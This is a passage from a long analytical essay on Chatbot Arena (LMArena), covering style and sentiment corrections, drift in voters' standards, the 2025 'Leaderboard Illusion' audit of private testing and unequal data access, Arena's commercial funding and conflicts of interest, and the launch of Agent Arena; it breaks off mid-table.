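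Arena already had a partial answer. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which estimates how much voters favour certain features of an answer and removes that advantage from the scores. It covers length and three kinds of formatting: lists, headers and bold text. On Arena's scale, the Bradley–Terry equation becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B + S)/400))

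S = 174 × (0.249 × length + 0.031 × lists + 0.024 × headers + 0.019 × bold)

S is model A's advantage from style in that battle, in Arena points. The four decimals are the coefficients that LMSYS estimated from the votes, and the factor 174 converts them into points.

Each feature enters as the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum. Length is counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 20/1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 20/60, or 0.33. The same 20-token gap counts for less between long answers, where a reader would barely notice it. LMSYS then rescales the features so that their coefficients can be compared.

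Suppose model A's answer has 600 tokens and model B's has 400, with the same formatting. The difference divided by the total is 200/1,000, or 0.2. If the rescaling turns 0.2 into one unit, A's extra length is worth 174 × 0.249, or about 43 points. If the models were equally strong, the longer answer would win 56% of the votes. If A wins 60% of such battles, its lead without style control is 70 points. Style control subtracts 43 and leaves 27, so A should win about 54% of battles in which both answers are the same length. One unit of lists, headers or bold text is worth only about five, four or three points, respectively.

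Style control estimates the models' strengths and the style coefficients together. If A and B were the only models and A's answers were always longer by the same proportion, it couldn't separate the two, because a 70-point lead with no effect of length would fit the votes exactly as well as a 27-point lead plus 43 points for length. The method works only because the difference in length varies from battle to battle, and the same model doesn't always give the longer answer.

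Style control lowered Grok-2-mini from sixth to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from sixth to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to tenth. ChatGPT-4o stayed first, and the experimental Maverick fell from second to fifth, with a score of 1,307. Fifth is still far above the released version's 32nd place, so style control seems to have removed only a small part of the advantage that Meta's tuning gave the experimental version. The rest could have come from friendliness, which the four features don't measure, or from more useful answers.

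### What the correction cannot separate

Good formatting can make an answer more useful. Someone comparing three phone contracts will find a table easier to use than three paragraphs, and a cook with messy hands benefits from numbered steps. Style control subtracts the average appeal of such features from a model's score, even when they help the user.

Length is even harder to separate from quality, because better answers are often longer. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a model that works through the problem step by step will write more and also be right more often. The equation doesn't include correctness, so the length coefficient may capture some of its effect. The coefficient for lists changed in a similar way. It was 0.111 with formatting alone in the equation and fell to 0.031 once LMSYS added length, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists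 and voters had mostly been responding to the length. The length coefficient might also shrink if someone could add correctness.

Style control also uses one set of coefficients for every prompt in a ranking. A user who asks for a one-line answer probably doesn't value extra length as much as one who asks for a business plan. In August 2025 LMArena noticed that style had different effects on its ranking of search models, and made ordinary Bradley–Terry scores the default there while it studied the effects.

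A randomised experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could produce plain and formatted versions of the same answer and show each voter one at random. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such trials.

### Friendliness and flattery

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and tone. It used a language model to sort answers into five categories from "very negative" to "very positive". Very positive answers won 64% of their battles against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. After the correction, the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, whose style is more neutral, rose noticeably.

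The one exception to voters' preference for cheerfulness was that very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests that this comes from users who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun.

The raw win rates overstate the effect of tone, because newer models tended to be more expressive and were often better in other ways too. In a regression that also included model strength, length and formatting, the coefficients for tone ranged from −0.043 for negative to 0.029 for very positive, compared with 0.238 for length. The coefficient for emojis was almost zero. Maverick's emojis therefore probably did not win it votes, although the tone that accompanied them may have.

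A positive tone can include flattery, as in LMArena's sample of a very positive answer, which begins by calling the user's question "very specific and delightful". But these data can't show whether voters reward agreement with the user. LMArena instructed the model that sorted the answers to ignore what the user had written, and tone doesn't indicate agreement, since a cheerful answer can correct a user's mistake. A direct test would need battles in which the user says something false and only one of the two answers points this out.

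### How far votes track accuracy

Voters can reward accuracy only if they notice errors. The Berkeley students who checked facts for Chiang and colleagues usually agreed with Arena's users, but favoured the stronger model more often than those users did. Votes therefore reflect accuracy, though less than careful judgments would.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji tested judges more directly by asking crowd workers, experts and language models to compare answers that contained deliberate flaws. Overall, the judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. This suggests that a fluent answer has an advantage over a clumsy one even when only the clumsy one is correct. But these judges were not Arena voters, and because the errors were planted, the study cannot show how often voters encounter them.

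Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 in *Who Defines "Best"?*. More than 1,000 of the prompts were bare greetings such as "hi there", which give a model nothing to be accurate about. Users still picked a winner in 79% of these battles, slightly more often than in the data set as a whole (72.5%).

Jung and colleagues interpret these choices as arbitrary. If they are right, the greetings add noise and slightly shrink the gaps between models. Voters may instead have consistently preferred the friendlier greeting, which would favour some models over others. One could test this by checking whether the same models keep winning. Either way, the effect on the ranking should be small, because greetings made up about 1% of the prompts and LMArena limits how many votes it counts on very common prompts.

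### Comparing scores across years

A vote also depends on what the voter has come to expect. "Both are bad" votes on unchanged models became more common between May 2023 and August 2024, and Chen and colleagues had to rule out causes other than the voters. Their main equation gives each of 2,231 pairs of fixed models its own baseline:

chance of a "both are bad" vote = baseline for the pair + β × months since May 2023

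Weaker pairs have higher baselines, so β does not change just because better models join the site. β measures only how verdicts on the same two models change over time. The rise of 1.71 percentage points a month is the estimate of β (standard error 0.18).

A provider could still have changed the settings behind a supposedly fixed model, which would usually alter the length of its answers. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on models whose answers had stayed about the same length, and found a rise of 1.16 points a month. Developers also changed the voting page's code 56 times. When the researchers compared votes only within the periods between those changes, the rise was 1.03 points a month.

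The most direct evidence comes from 1,292 voters who judged the same pair of models at least twice, more than a month apart. Their "both are bad" votes rose by 2.30 points a month, with a standard error of 0.68. Newcomers' first votes were also 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month later they arrived, so practice on Arena can't be the only cause. People's standards probably rose as they used better AI elsewhere, although closer attention to flaws would produce the same data.

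This drift can make an unchanged model appear to be getting worse. If "both are bad" votes in a model's battles rose from 12% in January 2024 to 20% in June, five months of drift at that year's rate of 1.91 points a month would more than explain the increase.

Arena can correct for this if it keeps some old models in its battles. Chen and colleagues looked at 18 fixed models, 17 of which appeared to be declining. For each model, they estimated the drift from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted the drift. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Retiring old models removes the reference points this method needs.

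Arena scores are safer, because the stronger model's share of the decisive votes held steady in 2024, with a margin of error of about plus or minus two percentage points. But a lead can still shrink if "both are bad" votes count as ties, as they do in Chen and colleagues' ratings. A model that wins two-thirds of the decisive votes leads its rival by about 75 points if 64% of all votes are decisive. If the decisive share kept falling at its 2024 rate, it would reach about 50% in seven months, and the lead would shrink to about 58 points, even though voters liked the model just as much relative to its rival.

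The order of the models would stay the same, so ranks are more comparable across years than leads in points. This is less certain for 2023, when the stronger model's share of decisive votes fell by several percentage points, although there were few votes and few models then. The study ends in August 2024, so it doesn't show whether standards have kept rising since.

### The case for asking voters

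Many requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer. Someone who has to give a speech at their sister's wedding, for example, can judge a draft better than any examiner. Tone and length are part of the quality of a speech, so correcting for them would remove some of what the user asked for. Jung and colleagues found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software, which casts doubt on LMArena's expectation that an open site will attract voters who represent AI users in general.

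Satisfaction is also worth measuring for its own sake. If a model's answers are all correct but so badly explained that people stop asking, the model is of little use to them. A company choosing a chatbot for its customers has good reason to care which answers people like, although this varies between groups.

Preferences also overlap with ability. Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, used Arena to estimate how much users had gained from better models. Improvements in model intelligence accounted for 61% of the gain for the average user, and 71% for coding. This suggests that voters reward more than style, though the remaining 39% for the average user is substantial.

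On this view, the experimental Maverick earned its second place because voters preferred its answers. Meta's mistake was to use that result to advertise a model that gave different answers.

This defence is strongest when users can judge an answer by reading it. The person with the wedding speech can do that, but someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together usually can't, and may vote for the more reassuring answer even if it is false. A hospital choosing a model for such questions needs a test with an answer key written by people who know which combinations are dangerous.

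## The 2025 audit of Chatbot Arena: private testing and unequal data

Meta tested many versions of Llama 4 on Arena before it advertised the experimental version's score. On 30 April 2025, less than four weeks after Llama 4's launch, Cohere published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of Arena by Shivalika Singh and twelve co-authors. *The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that a few large companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best score, and that the same companies received far more of Arena's user data than anyone else. The audit later appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

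Eight of the thirteen authors worked for Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs, and Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard. The other five were at universities, and one of them also worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit whose models Arena also ranks. The authors disclose Cohere's submissions and say the study began in November 2024, when they asked the organisers about Cohere's model Aya Expanse, which Arena seemed to be showing in too few battles. During those talks they learned that some providers were privately testing several variants.

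Cohere had a conflict of interest because it stood to gain if its models got more battles on Arena or if readers trusted its competitors' scores less. Arena also had one because it was defending its own leaderboard. Readers have reason to check both sides' numbers, and can easily do so for many of them.

### How the auditors found the private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* covers 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025, and draws on about two million battles. Most of these are older battles that Arena had published, usually without the users' prompts. The published battles contain no evidence about private testing, because Arena removes private battles before it releases data. The auditors therefore collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025, about 150 a day. All their findings about private variants come from this smaller sample and a few hundred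 battles on Arena's vision leaderboard, which ranks models on questions about images.

A script opened Arena, asked the two anonymous models "Who are you?" and recorded their answers. It then asked a trivial question, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. These votes should not have affected the ranking, since Arena discards battles in which a model reveals its identity. When a model with an unfamiliar code name kept naming the same company, the auditors attributed the model to that company.

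The auditors counted 27 private variants from Meta, ten from Google, seven from Amazon and four from Cohere, which had submitted its variants as part of the study. Meta had another 16 on the vision leaderboard. The auditors saw none from academic laboratories.

The evidence that a variant belonged to Meta is stronger for some than for others. A model called "kronus" named Meta 73 times. But seven of Meta's 27 variants, all called "unicorn-engine" and a number, gave only one to four usable answers each, and the quoted answers only call the model Llama. Other companies also build on Llama, and models can be wrong about who trained them, as when some of Arena's own test models replied that OpenAI had. If all seven belonged to someone else, Meta would still have had 20. The auditors also found 14 private models that they could not attribute to anyone, so the true number may be higher. Arena did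 not dispute the count in its claim-by-claim reply to the audit.

Arena did dispute that the testing was secret or reserved for favoured companies. It said that its rules for unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024, that any provider could submit as many variants as Arena had capacity for, and that large companies submitted more because they developed more. It added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for companies like OpenAI or xAI. However, Cohere started submitting private variants only after the organisers had told it about the practice. In the same reply, Arena promised that a future policy would explicitly allow providers to test several variants. Testing several variants seems to have been open to any provider that asked, but a provider that had only read the rules might not have known this.

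### Lucky variants and better-liked variants

Suppose a provider tests 27 private variants and publishes only the highest score. The winning variant may have scored highest by chance, or voters may actually prefer it to the other 26. Both raise the published score, but only the increase due to chance shrinks after the release.

Even if all 27 variants were identical, luck alone would tend to raise the published score. Suppose each score has a standard error of 10 points, roughly what 1,200 votes against opponents of similar strength would give. The highest of the 27 scores will then be about two standard errors above the true score on average. If the true score is 1,300, the provider can expect to publish about 1,320.

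Votes cast after the release don't share the earlier luck, so adding them shrinks the excess. If Arena pools the 1,200 test votes with 1,200 fresh ones, the excess falls from 20 points to about 10, and with 3,600 fresh votes it falls to about 5. Arena could remove the excess immediately by scoring a released model on fresh votes alone.

In practice the variants usually differ, because developers train them on somewhat different data or with different settings. Suppose the true scores of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the standard error is still 10. The measured scores will have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or 22.4 points, and the best of them will be about 45 points above the average variant. Chance accounts for 10²/(20² + 10²), or one-fifth, of this lead. As more people vote, the lead will shrink by about 9 points, but the other 36 will remain because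 Arena's users do prefer this variant.

The same arithmetic gives the gain for a provider that tests only three variants:

| Variants tested | Spread of true scores | Gain at launch | Part that fades | Part that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 (identical) | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 27 | 0 (identical) | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 19 | 4 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 | 45 | 9 | 36 |

Arena and the auditors give fairly similar estimates of how much of the gain from private testing is due to luck. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as fresh votes arrive. In an appendix, the auditors calculate a gain of 17.7 points for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. They multiply the standard error, 6.34 points, by √(2 ln N), where N is the number of variants. This common approximation for the best of N draws is too high when N is this small. The expected maximum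 of 50 draws from a normal distribution is about 2.25 standard errors, which would make the gain about 14 points.

The auditors and Arena disagree much more about the gain from real differences between variants. The auditors simulated these differences by drawing scores from a bell curve centred on 1,200. Arena objected that the auditors had chosen the curve's width arbitrarily, so the gain reflected that choice rather than anything measured on Arena. The objection is fair, because doubling the width would double the gain.

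The audit's preprint, revised in May 2025, also contains two results that cannot both come from one simulation. A box of main findings puts the gain from testing ten variants at about 100 points, while the main text and an appendix put the gain from testing 20 at about 50. Testing more variants cannot lower the expected best score. If 20 variants gain 50 points, their scores have a standard deviation of about 27, and ten such variants would gain about 41. In its reply, Arena disputes a claim of "100+ points", so the figure of 100 is probably left over from an earlier draft. The abstract of the NeurIPS version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives neither figure. It also no longer names Meta, and mentions "one provider" that tested 27 variants before releasing a model that ranked second.

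### Two tests on the real leaderboard

Cohere also tried the strategy on Arena itself. In March 2025 it submitted two copies of its model Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were the same. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

Arena replied that the gap is ordinary noise because the two scores' confidence intervals, which extend about 20 points either way, overlap. This is correct, since two identical models with such intervals would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But the reply does not address the auditors' point that a provider can gain from noise by keeping the higher score. The average gain from two copies is small, about six points.

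Cohere then compared two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. They scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. If voters liked both versions equally, a gap this large would appear only about 3% of the time, so they probably preferred one. The size of the lasting gain depends on how much a provider's variants usually differ, which a single pair cannot show. Providers that have tested dozens of variants could answer this question by publishing their scores.

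### Whether the lasting gain is a problem

Arena regards the lasting part of the gain from private testing as a benefit. "A good benchmark should help people find the best model," it wrote, and a provider that consults voters before choosing among its candidates can release a model that people like more. The published score is also accurate, since a new group of Arena voters would give the model about the same score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes the lasting gain as a selection bias that does not vanish, which is misleading if "bias" means an error in the released model's score.

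The complaint about unequal opportunity is stronger. Suppose provider A's variants average a true score of 1,200 and provider B's average 1,220. Provider A tests 27 variants on Arena and releases the winner, which has a true score of about 1,236 under the assumptions above. Provider B doesn't know that it can test several, so it picks one by other means and releases a model with a true score of about 1,220. A ranks above B even though B's models were better on average, and B would have stayed ahead if both had tested 27.

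Whether customers benefit from A's testing depends on why voters preferred the winning variant. If half of the variation among A's variants came from a friendly tone that appeals to Arena's voters but not to A's customers, about 18 of the 36 points would reflect no benefit to those customers. If a provider releases a different version from the one that won, as Meta did with Llama 4, its customers get none of the benefit.

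The independent developer Willison already knew that Arena previewed unreleased models, but was surprised by how many. Reiter (2025), who works on evaluating computer-generated text, partly blamed academics, calling it "a real shame" that they went along with such rankings instead of insisting on more meaningful evaluation.

### Who gets the battles

Every battle also gives the providers data, because each model receives the user's prompt. The auditors therefore looked at sampling rates, the share of a day's battles in which a model appears. Each battle involves two models, so all models' rates add up to 200%.

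The highest daily rate in the audit was for "enigma", a private Google variant that appeared in 52 of the 152 battles collected on 31 January 2025, or 34%. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 also reached 34% on one day. Meta's highest daily rate was 18%, while those of the Allen Institute and the startup Reka were both slightly above 3%.

Comparing each provider's highest daily rate exaggerates the differences between providers, much as publishing only the best of many variants does. With 150 battles a day, a model that Arena shows in 10% of all battles would, by chance, reach about 16% on the highest of 60 days. A provider with more days and models is likely to have a higher maximum. But this kind of chance variation cannot raise a rate from 3% to 34%.

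Arena said that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), published a month after the audit, sets a new model's sampling weight at 5 until it has 3,000 votes and 1 afterwards, while the ten highest-ranked models have a weight of 3. Similar weights could account for much of what the auditors saw, such as "enigma" appearing in 52 battles on a day when two older Google models appeared in ten and eight.

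The weights alone don't explain Reka's result, because the Reka model was also an unreleased variant and should have had the same weight as "enigma". The Reka model appeared in only 5 of 151 battles on its best day, 9 March. Meta was testing many variants around that time, and these may have taken most of the places for new models. If so, one provider's private testing reduced the votes and prompts that another received.

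### The dispute over shares of the data

The auditors estimated each provider's share of Arena's data from its share of all battles. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%. These two, Meta and Anthropic together had 62.8%, about 68 times as much as the Allen Institute, Stanford, Princeton and UC Berkeley combined. These are shares of the prompts sent to models, and two providers can hold the same prompt if their models were paired in a battle.

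Arena objected to the audit's figure of 8.8% of the data for open-source models and put the share for open models at 40.9%. Most of this gap comes from differing definitions. The auditors use "open-source" only for models under permissive licences. They count models such as Llama and Gemma separately as "open-weight", because anyone can download them but their licences restrict use. In the revised preprint, open-source models have 8.9% of the data and open-weight models 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure. On either count, about 60% of the data went to proprietary models, which only their owners can run.

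Proprietary models received more data in total partly because there were more of them. The audit's counts imply 119 proprietary models, with an average of about 0.52% of the data each. The 83 open-weight models averaged 0.36% and the 41 open-source models 0.22%. On average, a proprietary model therefore received about 1.4 times as much data as an open-weight model and 2.4 times as much as an open-source one.

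A company that runs its model on its own servers receives every prompt that Arena sends to that model. If another company hosts the model, the developer may have to ask Arena for data, and under its policy at the time, Arena offered only 20% of the model's battles. Private variants also bring in more prompts, since each variant has its own battles. Cohere reports that it collected 5.9% of the prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three.

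### What the data are worth

A stock of recent prompts is useful to a provider partly because some prompts recur on Arena. The auditors examined 197,217 single-question conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, and 9% reappeared either exactly or in very similar wording. Arena's live prompts thus make contamination harder than a fixed question set would, but don't rule it out.

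To measure the advantage, the auditors further trained (fine-tuned) a small Cohere model. They made three versions with the same amount of training, taking 0%, 30% and 70% of the examples from Arena battles. The remaining examples came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

They tested the versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts that Arena's developers had selected from users' conversations. GPT-4o compared each version's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the version with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the version with 70% won 49.9%. If human voters behaved like GPT-4o, the total improvement would be worth about 200 Arena points, and three-quarters of it would come from increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 30%.

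Arena pointed out that the experiment used ArenaHard, a fixed benchmark with an AI judge and no human labels, so a gain of 112% there (from 23.5% to 49.9%) does not establish any gain on Arena. The auditors justify using ArenaHard by citing a 98.6% correlation between its rankings and Arena's. That correlation comes from comparing different models, most of which had presumably not been tuned in this way. Training could raise a model's ratings from GPT-4o more than its ratings from people, and then the two rankings would diverge. The size of the benefit on Arena is therefore uncertain, but it seems unlikely to be zero, since practising on the kind of prompt that appears in a test usually helps.

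The auditors call the gain a sign of overfitting, meaning that a model learns the peculiarities of a test instead of a general skill. They cite scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of college subjects, which were 66.5% without Arena data, 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%. The Arena data didn't make the model more knowledgeable, but a model can get better at answering people's questions without learning more facts, and MMLU would not detect this. Testing the three versions on everyday requests from another chatbot's users would be more informative. If the version with 70% Arena data won there too, it would have learned something useful outside Arena.

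### Models that disappeared without notice

Arena cannot keep every model in its battles. It had collected about three million votes in two years, or roughly 4,100 a day. If it had split those votes equally among 243 models, a new model would have needed about three months to take part in 3,000 battles. With 38 active models, a new model needs two weeks.

Of 243 models, the auditors found 38 still active in spring 2025. The other 205 took part in ten or fewer battles on average between 3 March and 23 April. Arena's public code listed only 47 models as retired. For most of the other inactive models, Arena had apparently lowered the sampling rate to almost nothing without telling the provider. Arena did not contest this finding in its reply and promised to mark retired models clearly.

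The auditors also argue that retiring models puts open ones at a disadvantage. By their count, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source models had been retired or become inactive, compared with 80% of proprietary models. That difference is modest, but the difference in notice was much larger. The official list of retired models included 30% of the proprietary models but only 2.4% of the open-weight ones.

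A retired model's score can become out of date because the prompts on Arena change. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model unusually good at Russian would have gained from this change only if it was still in the battles.

The auditors illustrated the problem by simulating battles between four models on two kinds of task. Model D beat model B 10% of the time on one task and 80% of the time on the other. Most early battles used the task D was weak at, and most later ones used the task it was strong at. D ranked lower when the auditors retired it halfway through than when they kept it in, and the order of the other models changed too. The auditors chose these win rates themselves, so the simulation shows how retirement can distort a ranking but not how much it has distorted Arena's.

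### Which recommendations Arena adopted

*The Leaderboard Illusion* makes five recommendations. A year later, Arena's policy of 30 April 2026 had fully adopted one of them:

| Recommendation | Arena's policy of 30 April 2026 | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Only the provider receives a private variant's score, and it can withdraw the variant during testing | No |
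| Set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time | Every provider may test several, within Arena's capacity | No |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena reserves the right to retire models and gives examples of reasons | No |
| Choose the pairs that reduce uncertainty most | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments such as more battles for new and leading models | Partly |
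| List all retired models | A public list records every model retired from battles | Yes |

Arena does not let providers stop testing a model that is already public, and it publishes the score when the test is complete. Providers can therefore disclose scores selectively only before a model's release. For those cases, Arena relies on a "preliminary" tag, which expires after enough new votes. The tag is a reasonable remedy for scores inflated by luck, but it does not address the lasting gain from choosing the best-liked of many variants, which Arena does not consider a problem.

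The rules have also become less precise. LMArena's 2025 policy set a threshold of 2,000 fresh votes, which the 2026 policy replaces with "enough". In 2025, a model's score usually appeared after 3,000 votes, or sooner if its confidence interval became narrow. The minimum is now 1,000, although Arena says it typically collects more. The standard error is about 11 points at 1,000 votes, compared with 6.3 at 3,000, so the top score among 27 identical variants would be about 22 points too high at launch instead of 13.

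A limit of three variants at a time would help less than it appears to, because a provider could test nine groups of three and still choose the best of 27. The audit's main text proposes a better version, a limit for each model launch. It also suggests that providers disclose how many variants they have tested, which would be a smaller step than publishing every score but would let readers correct for luck. A reader who knows that a score is the best of 27, with a standard error of 10 points, can subtract up to 20 points until fresh votes arrive.

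Arena has good reasons to hesitate over two of the other proposals. Retiring the weakest 30% of each group, as the auditors suggest, could remove a proprietary model while keeping weaker open ones, which would preserve variety but give users worse answers. The auditors also want Arena to use the pairing rule from its own 2024 paper, but there the rule reduced the number of votes needed for accurate scores by only about 5%. Giving all public models an equal chance of being selected would serve the auditors' aim of fairness nearly as well. However, Arena's exceptions for new and leading models still favour providers that release many models or already rank high.

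None of the five recommendations directly limits how much data providers receive, and Arena's written rules on this have become looser. In 2025, the provider of an unreleased model could get samples of up to 20% of the votes. Under the 2026 policy, Arena shares conversation data with these providers "to help them improve their models", with no stated upper limit. Arena's current policy has the same wording.

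LMArena announced in 2025 that from 1 July it would release all the votes behind the public leaderboard, so that anyone could reproduce the ranking. The 2026 policy drops that promise and mentions only "a fraction of the data collected from the platform". Outsiders can still run Arena's ranking code on the votes it releases, but they would need all the votes to recompute the published scores.

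## Arena as a company paid by the laboratories it ranks

Arena was a university project for almost the whole period the auditors studied. On 17 April 2025, thirteen days before the audit came out, its founders announced that they were setting up a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025). LMArena said that some of the team had recently graduated from Berkeley and wanted to keep working on the site. They had not fully worked out a business model, but they knew that AI companies wanted neutral evaluations "to speed up model development", so their likely customers were the companies on the leaderboard.

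On 16 September 2025 LMArena launched its first paid product, AI Evaluations. By June 2026 the product had brought the company to $100 million in annualised revenue, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). That figure is a recent period's income scaled up to a full year, and equals roughly $8 million a month. Customers pay for what they use, and Arena's chief executive acknowledges that the income does not recur automatically the way subscription income does.

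Investors have raised their valuation of the company about fivefold since May 2025. The figures below come from SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) and HedgeCo's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026):

| Funding round | Amount raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | about $0.6 billion | no paid product yet |
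| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | more than $100 million |

The October valuation is about 31 times annualised revenue. That price makes sense only if investors expect much higher sales, which puts pressure on Arena to keep its customers and sell them more.

The venture capital firm Felicis led the January round with UC Investments, which manages the University of California's assets, so the university whose researchers started Arena now has a financial stake in it. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the October round. The investment arms of Salesforce and Dell joined them, as did Andreessen Horowitz, which had also invested in January. Some of these investors also have stakes in companies that Arena ranks. Khosla Ventures was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a funding round for Anthropic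 in 2025. They could gain from a provider's high rank as well as from Arena's profits.

### What customers buy and what stays free

LMArena sells a service called AI Evaluations to providers, other businesses and software developers. Customers get a detailed analysis of how a model performs with Arena's users, representative samples of the feedback for checking it, and a guaranteed delivery date. According to Sacra, a firm that analyses private companies, the bill grows with the number of evaluation campaigns, battles, votes and prompts. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* compares Arena to Nielsen, the company that measures television audiences and sells the figures to broadcasters.

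The public leaderboard and the battles remain free to visitors, whose prompts and votes make the paid service possible. LMArena promised to rank all publicly released models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest", and to offer flexible prices to nonprofits and developers of open-weight models.

A provider that pays Arena for a private comparison of five candidate models wants accurate results, because a flattering score for the wrong candidate would lead it to release a worse model. On the public leaderboard, it wants the highest score it can get. Arena therefore has a stronger commercial incentive to be accurate in the results that only customers see.

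### The conflict-of-interest argument

The case against this arrangement has four premises:

1. Companies whose models Arena ranks pay Arena.
2. Arena gains from keeping them as customers.
3. Arena has discretion over choices that affect the scores.
4. Outsiders cannot fully check how Arena uses that discretion.

If all four are true, Arena has a conflict of interest. Readers can't rule out that this affects the ranking, but the conflict alone doesn't prove that it does.

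Arena does not dispute that providers pay it, and Felicis says that the world's leading model developers use the paid product. Arena says that nobody has to pay to appear on the leaderboard. But it still has a financial interest in keeping large customers, and the strength of that interest depends on how concentrated its revenue is. If five providers accounted for most of the $100 million, each would have far more influence than if the money came from thousands of small businesses.

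Arena argues that, although it gains from keeping the laboratories as customers, its commercial interest lies in staying neutral. When the founders announced the company, LMArena called neutrality and the community's trust "essential to the success of our business". TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026) likewise describes the company's independence from the laboratories as central to what it offers.

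Arena has a good financial reason not to sell ranks outright, because discovery could cost it far more than the sale would earn. Suppose that favouring one provider would earn Arena $2 million, while discovery would cost it a year's revenue of $100 million. The favour would be profitable only if the chance of discovery was below 2%, and several employees would probably have to keep the secret. This reason is weaker for small decisions that have an innocent explanation. If Arena retired a rival provider's model a month early, outsiders might notice the decision but could hardly prove the motive.

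Arena's customers compete with one another, so favouring one would harm others that pay. This gives paying companies some protection against bias towards a single competitor, but it gives much less to groups that pay little or nothing, such as university laboratories. If payment does influence Arena, the effect may be easier to find in rules that suit large providers in general than in any one model's rank.

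Arena's policy lets it decide how often models appear, when to retire them and how many private variants to test. Reweighting the votes corrects only for uneven pairing of models. Arena also decides which rankings to publish. In July 2026 it added one that takes factual accuracy into account, which could lower the rank of a popular model that makes factual errors.

A provider's spending may also raise its rank even if Arena does not abuse its discretion. Sacra's account of the pricing suggests that a larger budget buys more tests before release. If so, a rich provider can compare more private variants and release the one that voters like best.

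Training on Arena's data can also improve a model's ranking. Arena had objected that the auditors' training experiment used a fixed benchmark, but in October 2026 it reported a benefit on the live leaderboard for image generators. Arena further trained the model FLUX.2-dev using five million of its users' votes, together with rewards based on written criteria, and the model rose to second place on the text-to-image leaderboard. The votes may account for only part of the gain, but the result makes concerns about unequal access to Arena's data harder to dismiss.

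Arena says that "anyone can audit our leaderboard" using its open ranking code and the part of its data that it releases. The smaller that part is, the less an audit can detect. With a random tenth of the votes, a margin of error of 5 points would grow to about 16, because precision depends on the square root of the number of votes. An auditor could then detect a score 50 points too high but would probably miss one 10 points too high. Arena also chooses which votes to release, so the auditor would have to trust that they were a fair sample.

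Universities are the obvious place to look for auditors, but Arena now supports some of their researchers. It announced the first group in September 2026, under an academic partnerships programme that calls for proposals twice a year. The programme may well produce useful work, but academics who hope for this support have a reason to soften their criticism of Arena.

### Whether payment has changed a rank

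There is no public evidence that a payment to Arena has changed a model's rank. The 2025 audit could not have found such an effect from AI Evaluations, because the audit's data end about five months before the service began. The service therefore cannot have caused the unequal sampling that the auditors found, although Arena may already have hoped to sell to the large providers.

A proper test would need a list of Arena's customers and the dates of their contracts. Researchers could then check whether a provider's models did better on Arena, relative to other benchmarks, after the provider became a customer. Publishing the list would not have to reveal any customer's results, and would be a smaller change than replacing direct payments with pooled funding.

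The conflict is more direct when Arena tests its own products. In October 2026 it released a new version of Max, a router that chooses which AI model should handle each request. Arena reported that Max matched the best models on Agent Arena, the company's ranking of AI agents, at 37% lower cost. Arena designed the benchmark, ran it and stood to gain from the result, although no provider's money was involved.

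### Agent Arena: ranking without votes

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task with tools, for example by running programs or searching the web. In mid-2026 Arena began to rank models on such work, using sessions in which visitors give an agent a real job. In one week it recorded 160,480 tasks, of which 17.5% were writing code and 10.8% were research. The visitor works with a single agent and does not vote between two answers. At launch, Arena used five signals instead:

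| Signal | What counts | Where the judgment comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's final click on "approve" or "disapprove" | The user |
| Praise or complaint | Whether praise outnumbers complaints in the user's messages | The user's words, as Arena classifies them |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepts a fix after correcting the agent | The user's reaction, as Arena classifies it |
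| Bash recovery | How many more commands the agent needs after one fails | The computer's log |
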